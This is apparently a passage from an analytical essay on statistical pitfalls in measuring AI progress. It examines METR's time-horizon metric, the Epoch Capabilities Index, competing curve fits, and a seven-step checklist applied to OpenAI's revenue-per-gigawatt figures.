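The December post claimed that METR's exponential trend appears "almost tautologically" once METR assumes a logistic curve, because a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. To demonstrate this, the post recovered the straight line on a logarithmic axis using only each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths, and the same slope of 0.7 for every model. Because the calculation ignored results on individual tasks, it would have given the same horizons if the models had failed the short tasks and passed the long ones.

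This shows that the horizon contains little information beyond accuracy, but it does not show that the trend was inevitable, because accuracy could have followed any path. If scores had risen by 12, 6 and 3 points in successive years, the horizon would have grown by factors of 4, 2 and 1.4, and the line would have bent downwards. If scores had stalled, the line would have been flat. The logistic fit produces exponential growth only if scores rise steadily.

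A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that the logistic curve wasn't essential either. Replacing it with a straight line in the logarithm of task length still produced an exponential trend. Another participant had avoided assuming any overall curve by using a local linear regression to estimate each model's success rate near each task length, then keeping every length at which the rate could plausibly be 50%. The intervals were somewhat wider, because the method doesn't use distant tasks, but the trend was similar. The post's author then moved towards the view that the logistic fit didn't matter, and guessed that the trend would have failed only if models had gone months without progress.

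The METR employee attributed the exponential trend to the roughly logarithmic spread of task lengths and the roughly linear improvement in raw scores. METR chose that spread, but it mainly affects the scores, not the horizon. If METR had instead spread its tasks evenly in minutes up to 30 hours, models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours would score about 3%, 7%, 13% and 27%. The scores would accelerate, but the horizon would still double at each step. METR needed human timings and a rough idea of where each model starts to fail, but no particular curve, to find that AI models advanced by a steady factor from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of several hours.

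The post also argued that success falls neatly with task length only because METR included many very short tasks. When a participant repeated the regression without them, the slope hardly changed, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Someone who had worked on the suite replied that a narrower range lowers R² even when the relation is real. If every task took 47 minutes, length could not explain any of the variation in success. That is correct, but it also means that the 0.83 depends heavily on the range of task lengths, as did the fit between headcount and wage bills in the earlier example.

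The post's objection to the small number of tasks is more damaging. During 2025 the horizons of frontier models rose through the range of one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four hours, and the logistic fit gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. One or two more successes could have changed that result considerably. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between individual models, but it matters much less for a trend that runs from seconds to hours.

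### Hours as a measure of ability

One critic accepted the trend in hours but, in a 2026 essay on how to measure AI capability, questioned what it implies about ability. Psychologists who study response times often use a model of the form

human time = constant × e^(difficulty − ability)

Each additional unit of difficulty then multiplies the time a person needs by 2.7. If AI systems master one more unit of difficulty every year, their progress in difficulty is linear, but their time horizon grows 2.7-fold a year. On this account, the exponential growth reflects how much longer people take on harder tasks, rather than anything about AI.

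Completion times on many tests are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and differences in ability roughly multiply completion times. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR had timed only people like these engineers, and the ratio held for every task, all horizons would be a tenth as long but would grow at the same rate.

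Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The critic also pointed out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Few people would accept that. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids the problem, but it also turns the exponential into a straight line.

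A METR researcher suggested why task length might grow exponentially with difficulty. A harder task often consists of several tasks from the level below, as a shopping trip consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each task contains three from the level below, human time triples with each level. This supports the critic's formula. It also gives the extra hours some meaning, because a system that can do tasks at the higher level replaces three times as much human work per task.

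The best argument for measuring ability in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an eight-hour task usually costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, regardless of how much harder it feels. "AI can complete tasks that take people twice as long" also has a definite meaning, unlike "AI is twice as capable".

Time horizons on METR's tasks, measured in hours, translate poorly into economic value. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limits, one of its main creators at METR wrote that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI system with twice the horizon may need half as many corrections from a person, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The researcher also wrote that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price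 and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, and the METR researcher could not explain why.

Human time is also an imprecise guide to how hard a task is for AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from 2026, allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. It estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long. A statistician who works with METR pointed out that some of this spread probably comes from errors in the recorded human times.

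### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, doesn't use human times. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, so that analysts can compare models even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and the link function σ is the logistic function. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model's capability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. Epoch AI can put all the benchmarks on one scale because the scores of models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty.

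The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It could have chosen 0 and 1, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The values have meaning only in terms of benchmark scores. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at its medium setting with an ECI of 142, a score of 78% on a set of mathematics competition problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

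The ECI equation is almost the same as METR's. If C is log h and D is log t, the only difference is that α belongs to the benchmark in the ECI equation and to the AI model in METR's. But Epoch AI publishes C, while METR publishes h, which is e^C, so steady improvement in capability appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's. If Epoch AI published e^C, the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimated would become exponential growth of 73% a year. Most of the apparent difference between the ECI's gentle slope and the time horizon's rapid growth comes from this choice of scale.

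METR has an advantage because it measures the difficulty of its tasks in human time, independently of the AI results. Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty and capability from the same scores. The size of a step on the ECI therefore depends on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If an analyst stretched the upper half of the capability scale and the benchmark curves with it, every predicted score would stay the same, but a steady trend would become an accelerating one. Without the assumption about shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

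The 2026 essay treats the choice between common link functions as a fairly minor problem in practice. The models' ranks alone give a similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97 between rank and ECI. The essay treats changes in the benchmarks themselves as a greater risk, especially for claims that progress has become faster.

### The acceleration of 2024

The acceleration that Ho and colleagues found around April 2024 also appears in the published index. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warns that the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that growth in the time horizon similarly became 40% faster in October 2024. Forecasters have used each measure to confirm the other. For example, *METR time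 horizons now 10x year* uses the ECI to check whether the horizon's faster growth comes from METR's choice of tasks.

The check is weaker if both measures have the same flaw, as the critic suspects. Benchmarks released since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. They also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. METR's suite has a similar division. Roughly the easiest quarter of it consists of very short tasks called SWAA, and most of the rest comes from HCAST, a set of longer software tasks. Raw scores began to rise faster when models passed about 25%, where the short tasks end.

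Long tasks are likely to separate models more sharply because they require many successful steps. A model that completes each step 98% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row 36.4% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 60.5% of the time. A one-point difference on a one-step task therefore grows to about 24 points on a 50-step task.

Sharper tests alone don't make the time horizon grow faster. If METR's formula holds with a low α for the short tasks and a high α for the long ones, both curves still cross 50% at the same length, h. Epoch AI's method is also meant to account for differences in sharpness, through α_b. A false acceleration appears only if the formula fits badly, for example because METR uses one slope per model for both sets of tasks.

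METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes such a misfit. When METR's analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. The change had a substantial effect only on Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so the misfit can't explain an acceleration that began in 2024.

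Leaving out the SWAA tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%. This is reassuring about recent models but is little evidence about the earliest ones, which could do almost none of the other tasks in the suite. METR argues in its January note that it doesn't matter whether the horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the long-run trend is similar. It matters more for the acceleration, because a different early slope would change how much faster the later one appears. Five years of doubling every seven months contain 8.6 doublings. If the starting point were six times as high and the end point the same, there would be only six doublings, one every ten months.

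Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for the acceleration on four measures. It fitted several curves to each measure and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures, the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks, showed strong evidence of faster progress relative to a single linear trend from 2023 onwards. Across these three, two separate linear trends predicted best, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models. The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

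The critic sees the exception as support, because WeirdML is a single benchmark whose content didn't shift towards newer, sharper tests. The mathematics index did shift, since only one of its benchmarks dates from before 2024, and that one separates models 30–40% less sharply than the others. But the same pattern would appear if reasoning models really had improved much faster at mathematics and software than at other things, and the critic calls the evidence far from conclusive. Analysts could learn more by running old and new models on a fixed set of older tests that are still hard enough to separate them.

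The lengths of METR's longest tasks may be another source of error. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current suite, reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions. METR's staff estimated the lengths of the other 26. If those estimates are systematically too high, the horizons of the newest models are too long and growth has accelerated less than it seems. Changing the tasks also changed the trend. From 2023 onwards, the horizon doubled every 131 days on the current suite, compared with 165 days on the original one.

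### How much METR's own choices matter

METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions began with an error in its fitting procedure, which penalised steep slopes until March 2026. The penalty made the curves too shallow and the 50% horizons of recent models too long. Correcting the error lowered those horizons by as much as 20%.

The analyst then tried 11 other ways to fit success against task length, including curves with thicker tails, smoothing methods and a simple moving average. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other models varied less. To compare the methods, the analyst repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks and predicted the results on it. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of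 a little over eight hours.

| Change to METR's standard analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

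The correction for errors in task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of the strongest models. The analyst added more random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The effect of the added error varied so much between simulations that the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

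The result for private tasks comes almost entirely from five public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR found no sign in basic checks that the model had memorised them.

Even the lowest figure in the table would not change the long-run trend much. Cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours and 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. But most of these corrections lower the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', so they have a much greater effect on whether the line bends upwards, which forecasters need to know to choose between curves.

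### Exponential, hyperbolic and sigmoid curves

In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date like the models of world output described earlier. METR rejected a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowdown and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

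Later that year, an analyst claimed that a hyperbola fitted better, with a total squared error of 0.21 compared with 1.29 for an exponential. Another reader of the code found that the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then measured both errors in the original units. When the exponential was also fitted to the horizons themselves, its error was 0.11. It also fitted better than the hyperbola when both were fitted to the logarithms. The analyst accepted the correction.

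The choice of units determines how much each model influences the fit. In minutes, a 10% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the sum of squares, while a 100% error on a horizon of 5 minutes adds 25. A fit in minutes therefore depends mainly on the last few models. A fit in logarithms weights equal percentage errors equally, so the early models have as much influence as the recent ones.

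The same difference in scale affects the best-known sigmoid. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found that growth had already begun to slow on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and they present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

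The sigmoid still implied a testable ceiling, because a sigmoid of this kind is at half its maximum when growth begins to slow. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5, the ceiling was below about 4.6 hours. On the current suite, METR gave GPT-5 about 3.6 hours, which raises the equivalent ceiling to about 7 hours. The table compares this ceiling with two exponential trends that start from GPT-5 in August 2025. One doubles every seven months, which was METR's original doubling time, and the other doubles every four months, which reflects the faster growth since 2024.

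| Curve | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | below 7 hours | below 7 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 6.5 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 17 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The figure of about 17 hours comes from Globaia, a secondary source, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The faster exponential was closest both times. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ridicules the Ge sigmoid because the next model released was far above it. That criticism is fair for the central estimates, but the uncertainty is larger than the chart suggests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, as of 6 October 2026.

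| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

The interval for Opus 4.6 includes all the predictions for February 2026 except the lowest values the sigmoid allows. Progress also looks different at the two success rates, since the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly criticizes the intervals for two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

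Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of one S-curve for basic language models and another for reasoning. Each new technology can then keep growth roughly exponential until it too levels off. The model stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026 and flattens afterwards, so the data up to April can't test the predicted flattening.

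*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under this rule, the probability that a trend which has lasted T years survives another s years is T/(T + s). Counting from 2019, AI progress has followed its trend for seven years, so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. But the result depends on the starting date. If the trend changed in 2024, its current form is about two years old, and the chance rises to 50%.

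The reanalysis that allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty fitted four paths for the growth of ability: a linear one, which makes the horizon grow exponentially; two that curve upwards; and one that levels off. On data up to December 2025, the four predicted individual task results almost equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. A METR researcher objected that the older data, back to 2019, should favour a linear path or a slight upward curve. When the analyst included those data, the four still fitted about equally well.

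A different definition of the horizon can create a singularity with little change in the data. One analyst proposed defining the horizon as the task length at which an AI model's success rate falls below that of people. If the model's success declines no faster with length than people's does, the two curves may never cross, and the horizon becomes infinite. When the two slopes are close, the formula divides by a number near zero. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. When the analyst assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon fell to 36 minutes. The analyst took this as a sign that METR needs better human timings, and warned against taking the larger figure literally.

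METR's suite can't currently settle these disagreements. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of its tasks. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the data provide little evidence of where the strongest models begin to fail. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the last update recorded on its page.

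A separate suite measures the time horizon of AI models when they have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast*, by the suite's developers, extrapolated results from 2019 to April 2026 and gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The extrapolation was therefore years too slow. The range for Astra is so wide because the model is close to completing this suite as well.

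## Checks a forecaster can apply

A forecaster who finds a close fit can test it in seven steps. The first is to write out the formulas behind the data, which determine what to simulate in the second. The simulation shows how good a fit to expect when there is no real relation. The other five steps use data, and some need measurements that nobody has published.

OpenAI's comparison of its annualised revenue with its computing capacity can serve as the test case. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made the comparison in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). She gave capacity in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that the computers draw.

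| Year | Capacity (GW) | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per GW ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

Annualised revenue combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026, carrying a Wall Street Journal report). It is not a measure of what the company earned during the year.

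On logarithmic axes, the three points give a slope of 1.02 and an R² of 0.9998. Friar wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute". She also claimed that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

### 1. Write out the formulas and predict the slope

For each series, a forecaster can list every calculation between the original measurements and the plotted number, including prices, conversion factors and rules for filling gaps, and mark any quantity that appears in both series. The forecaster can then substitute the definitions and simplify, because quantities sometimes cancel, as employment did in Shaikh's labour values.

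When the series come from multiplying and dividing, their logarithms are sums:

log x = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … and log y = q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + …

Each z is the logarithm of one input. Its coefficient is 1 if the formula multiplies by that input, −1 if it divides by it, and 0 if it leaves it out. If the inputs are unrelated and have variances v₁, v₂ and so on, the construction alone produces

slope = Σpqv ÷ Σp²v

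R² = (Σpqv)² ÷ (Σp²v × Σq²v)

Suppose an analyst plots cost per user against revenue per user for a group of companies. Both measures have the number of users as their denominator. If log users has a variance of 0.6, and log cost and log revenue each have a variance of 0.2, the shared denominator alone would produce a slope of 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and an R² of 0.56. A fitted slope of 0.78 would need little further explanation, but a slope of 1.2 would need another cause.

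This check finds imputed data and shared components if the compiler documented the formulas. It misses correlations between series that share no inputs but grew over the same years. It can also flag a harmless identity, because y = x × (y/x) holds for any two series. The identity is a problem only if someone used x to calculate y, or if an analyst presents a stable y/x as a separate discovery.

For OpenAI, the identity is

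revenue = capacity × revenue per GW

Nothing in Friar's article suggests that OpenAI calculated its revenue from its capacity. The slope is therefore free to take any value:

slope = 1 + Cov(log capacity, log revenue per GW) ÷ Var(log capacity)

The slope equals 1 when revenue per GW does not change with capacity. So the fit shows only that OpenAI earned about $10 billion per GW in each of the three years. That is informative, since the ratio could have doubled or halved, but the slope and the R² add nothing to it.

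The ratio of revenue to capacity also depends on more than the technology. It is the product of the share of capacity that serves customers, the work each GW does, and the revenue from each unit of work. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about half of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and development, so much of the capacity was not serving customers. Prices also change quickly. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar reported an 80% price cut for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each unit of capacity running that model would have to process five times as many paid tokens to earn the same revenue.

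At least three explanations fit a stable ratio. A shortage of computers may have limited sales, as Friar argues. Revenue may have determined how much capacity OpenAI could rent, which Friar also supports. She wrote in January that revenue funds the next wave of compute, and in July that revenue is one of the things OpenAI considers before investing. Or revenue and capacity may each have tripled every year for separate reasons.

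### 2. Simulate the construction without the relation

A null model shows how impressive the fit is. The algorithm is as follows.

1. List the inputs that someone measured separately, and the formulas and filters that turn them into the plotted series.
2. Generate random values for each input, with the same spread, growth and year-to-year persistence as the real ones, but independently of the other inputs.
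3. Pass these values through the same formulas and filters, keeping the same number of observations and the same gaps.
4. Fit the same curve and record its slope and R².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Count how many runs give a result at least as striking as the real one. If k of n runs do, the probability of such a result under the null model is about (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1).
7. Add the supposed relation to the simulation and run it again. If the results look the same with and without it, the real data can't show whether it exists.

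If the analyst tried ten curves on the real data and kept the best, they have to do the same with each simulated run. Otherwise the null model leaves out the persistent search for a good fit that Felipe and Holz noticed in work on production functions.

The choice of random process matters most for time series. Forecasters often shuffle the years, but this destroys the trends, so almost any pair of growing series will fit better than its shuffled versions. Preserving the trends can cause the opposite error. If capacity drove revenue, a null model that reproduces revenue's growth also reproduces part of capacity's effect, so a genuine relation between two smooth series may look no better than chance.

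For the OpenAI figures, suppose capacity and revenue grow every year by random factors between 2 and 5, each drawn independently and evenly on a logarithmic scale. With three yearly points, R² can't fall below 0.81, and its median is about 0.99. About 90% of the fitted slopes lie between 0.7 and 1.5, and one in six is within 0.05 of 1.

An R² as high as 0.9998 is less common, occurring in about 7% of runs, but the published capacity figures are too coarse to support four decimal places. Epoch AI allows for an error of 0.05 GW in each figure because OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1. If the true figure for 2023 was 0.15 GW, R² drops to 0.994, which is ordinary for unrelated series in this simulation.

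### 3. Compare growth rates

A forecaster can next regress the yearly change in log y on the yearly change in log x, with an intercept. If x affects y quickly, y should grow unusually fast in the years when x does. A shared time trend alone would not produce this pattern.

As the work on experience curves showed, very smooth growth leaves this regression with almost nothing to work on. Measurement error is another source of false alarms. Each yearly change contains the errors of two readings, so

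fitted slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + 2e²)

V is the variance of the true yearly changes in log x, and e is the standard deviation of the error in each reading. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 and e is also 0.05, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.33. Analysts can reduce this bias by using changes over several years instead of one, if the record is long enough.

Comparing year-to-year changes does not remove the effect of shared components and can make it worse, because an error in a shared input may be large compared with true growth over a single year.

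OpenAI's three figures give only two growth rates. Capacity grew 3-fold and then 3.2-fold, and revenue grew 3-fold and then 3.3-fold. A line always passes through two points exactly, so the regression tests nothing. The small rise in capacity growth may not be real, because the figures are rounded and growth in 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

### 4. Hindcast against a forecast that uses only time

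A forecaster can hindcast both the relation and a plain exponential trend in time from every possible starting year, then compare the errors. Lafond and colleagues fit each forecast to a fixed window, usually five yearly changes. They warn that errors from overlapping forecasts are not independent, so 100 such errors give less evidence than 100 independent ones. Simulating many similar data sets and hindcasting them in the same way shows how much the results vary by chance.

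A forecaster can run the hindcast twice, once with the true later values of x and once with x forecast from its own past. If the relation beats the time trend only with the true values, it doesn't improve a forecast for a given date, though it may still help with questions such as what happens if a company builds more capacity.

As with experience curves, a tie with the baseline should not count as a refutation if x grew steadily. A spurious relation can also match the baseline for as long as both trends last.

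In the OpenAI data, only 2025 is available for a hindcast. Revenue tripled in 2024, and tripling it again gives $18 billion. Applying the ratio of $10 billion per GW to the actual 1.9 GW gives $19 billion, slightly closer to the true figure of just over $20 billion. But a forecaster at the end of 2024 would have had to predict capacity too. Tripling 0.6 GW gives 1.8 GW, and the ratio then gives $18 billion, the same as the time trend.

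A forecaster can test the time trend against the 2026 figures, which Friar did not have in January. Revenue grew about 3.2-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, and continuing that trend gives $47 billion at the end of September 2026 and $57 billion at the end of November. Friar said in a November interview that the company finished September close to $50 billion. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed people, also gives $50 billion for the end of November. The trend was therefore about 5% too low for September and, if the unnamed sources are right, 15% too high for November.

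Not every report agrees. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, put the annualised figure near $70 billion in late September. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes $70 billion as a year-end projection that OpenAI gave investors in early October.

An accounting identity helps to choose between the September figures of $50 billion and $70 billion, because revenue for a quarter is one-fourth of the average annualised rate over that quarter. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that Friar told CNBC the business grew 70% over the third quarter. If the annualised rate rose smoothly by 70% to reach $50 billion, it averaged about $39 billion, and the quarter's revenue was about $9.7 billion. If it rose the same way to $70 billion, the quarter's revenue was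 about $13.6 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports $10 billion, from one unnamed source. The $50 billion figure fits that much better, assuming that Friar's 70% refers to the annualised rate.

The other half of the test is missing because OpenAI has not published its operating capacity for 2026. It announced that it had reached 10 GW in the United States, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, so the total can't be compared with the 1.9 GW in use at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that 0.6 GW was in operation in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, but that is only one site.

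A forecaster can still write down the prediction now. If revenue per GW has not changed since 2025, annualised revenue of $50 billion requires about 4.75 GW. Much more capacity than that would mean the ratio had fallen. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to have low-double-digit GW of capacity within a year (Quartz, 2026). At 10 GW, the old ratio implies $105 billion, while the time trend gives $86 billion for April 2027. These forecasts are close enough that a single result between them would do little to show which is more accurate.

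### 5. Measure one side independently

If a formula connects the two series, a forecaster can replace one of them with a measurement that doesn't use the formula, such as invoices in place of costs that the dataset's compiler calculated from chip-hours. This is the best test for imputed data, and it also removes errors that came from an input both series shared. It can't detect a shared time trend, because careful, separate measurements of two unrelated growing quantities will still rise together. The fit may also get worse only because the new measurement is noisy.

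Counting publications is a poor way to establish that sources are independent. According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the memo OpenAI sent investors in April repeats the capacity figures from January, so the two documents are really one source. Infobae likewise bases its account of OpenAI's flat revenue on the same Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carries.

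Epoch AI offers a better comparison. It estimated how many chips OpenAI was renting at the end of 2024 and 2025, using rental prices and press reports that the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The estimates are 506,000 and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the rated speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. That is 3.2-fold growth, the same as in the power figures. The estimates are uncertain, with a 90% interval of 297,000 to 773,000 for 2024, but they make it less likely that OpenAI's capacity figures are badly wrong.

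The spending figures are also evidence against the simplest version of reverse causation, in which OpenAI spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute. Its cloud bill was 113% of year-end annualised revenue in 2024 and 82% in 2025. Revenue could still affect capacity indirectly, by making it easier to raise money. Epoch AI says rapid growth in both revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute.

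### 6. Look for cases where the trends separated

A period in which x slowed while y did not, or the reverse, is often the most informative part of a record. For experience curves, wartime orders created such periods by changing production for reasons unrelated to cost. The forecaster should first write down what each explanation predicts for the period, including how long an effect should take to appear, because a delayed effect can otherwise look absent. The difference may also have come from something else that changed in the same months.

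OpenAI's revenue growth was uneven enough in 2026 to make such a test possible. Revenue grew 70% in the third quarter, according to Friar, and not at all in the next two months, according to the unnamed sources. If capacity had kept to its earlier trend, it would have grown 32% and then 21% over those periods, so revenue per GW would have risen 28% and then fallen 17%. But new data centres open in large blocks, so capacity probably grew unevenly too. Quarterly capacity figures would therefore be more useful than several more year-end totals.

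News reports explain the change of pace by demand. Hindustan Times attributes the flat months largely to the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, and The Straits Times attributes the earlier surge to new models, lower prices and AI agents. If that is right, more computers would not have raised sales in October and November. This doesn't contradict Friar's claim about 2023 to 2025, when a shortage of compute may well have held the company back. Her January article allows for both, describing capacity as sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind it.

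Other companies provide a second kind of separation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold during 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and that its revenue has recently grown about tenfold a year. On these figures, the slope of log revenue against log compute is ln 10 ÷ ln 5.7, or 1.3, and revenue per H100-equivalent rose by about three-quarters in a year. The evidence is weak, because Epoch AI estimated the two compute figures by different methods and the 2025 one relies on a capacity estimate from OpenAI, a competitor. If the errors are independent, compute growth could plausibly have been between 3.4-fold and 9.5-fold. Even so, the evidence gives no reason to expect a constant $10 billion per GW across the industry.

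### 7. Repeat the fit on another defensible scale

Finally, a forecaster can replace each scale with another reasonable one and see whether the conclusion still holds. For example, capability can be reported as a time horizon or as its logarithm, and cost can be reported per token or per task. This check exposes results that depend on a single choice of unit or link function, but it misses assumptions that both scales share. It will also flag some sound results, because a relation that is straight on one scale will be curved on many others. The forecaster should therefore decide beforehand which feature needs to hold on both scales, such as the direction of the relation or a change in its slope.

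The table compares four measures of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew 3.3-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, and each slope is ln 3.3 divided by the natural log of the factor by which that measure of compute grew.

| Measure of compute | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power disclosed by OpenAI | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2-fold | 1.04 |
| H100-equivalents, from power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5-fold | 0.80 |
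| H100-equivalents, from cloud spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2-fold | 1.02 |
| Cloud bill for the year | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold | 1.38 |

Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so compute inferred from power, measured in H100-equivalents, grew faster than power. Revenue per H100-equivalent fell 26% in 2025, while revenue per GW rose 5%. Revenue per GW is therefore stable, but revenue per operation may not be, and operations are closer to what customers use. Epoch AI's error margins are too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.80 from one of 1.02.

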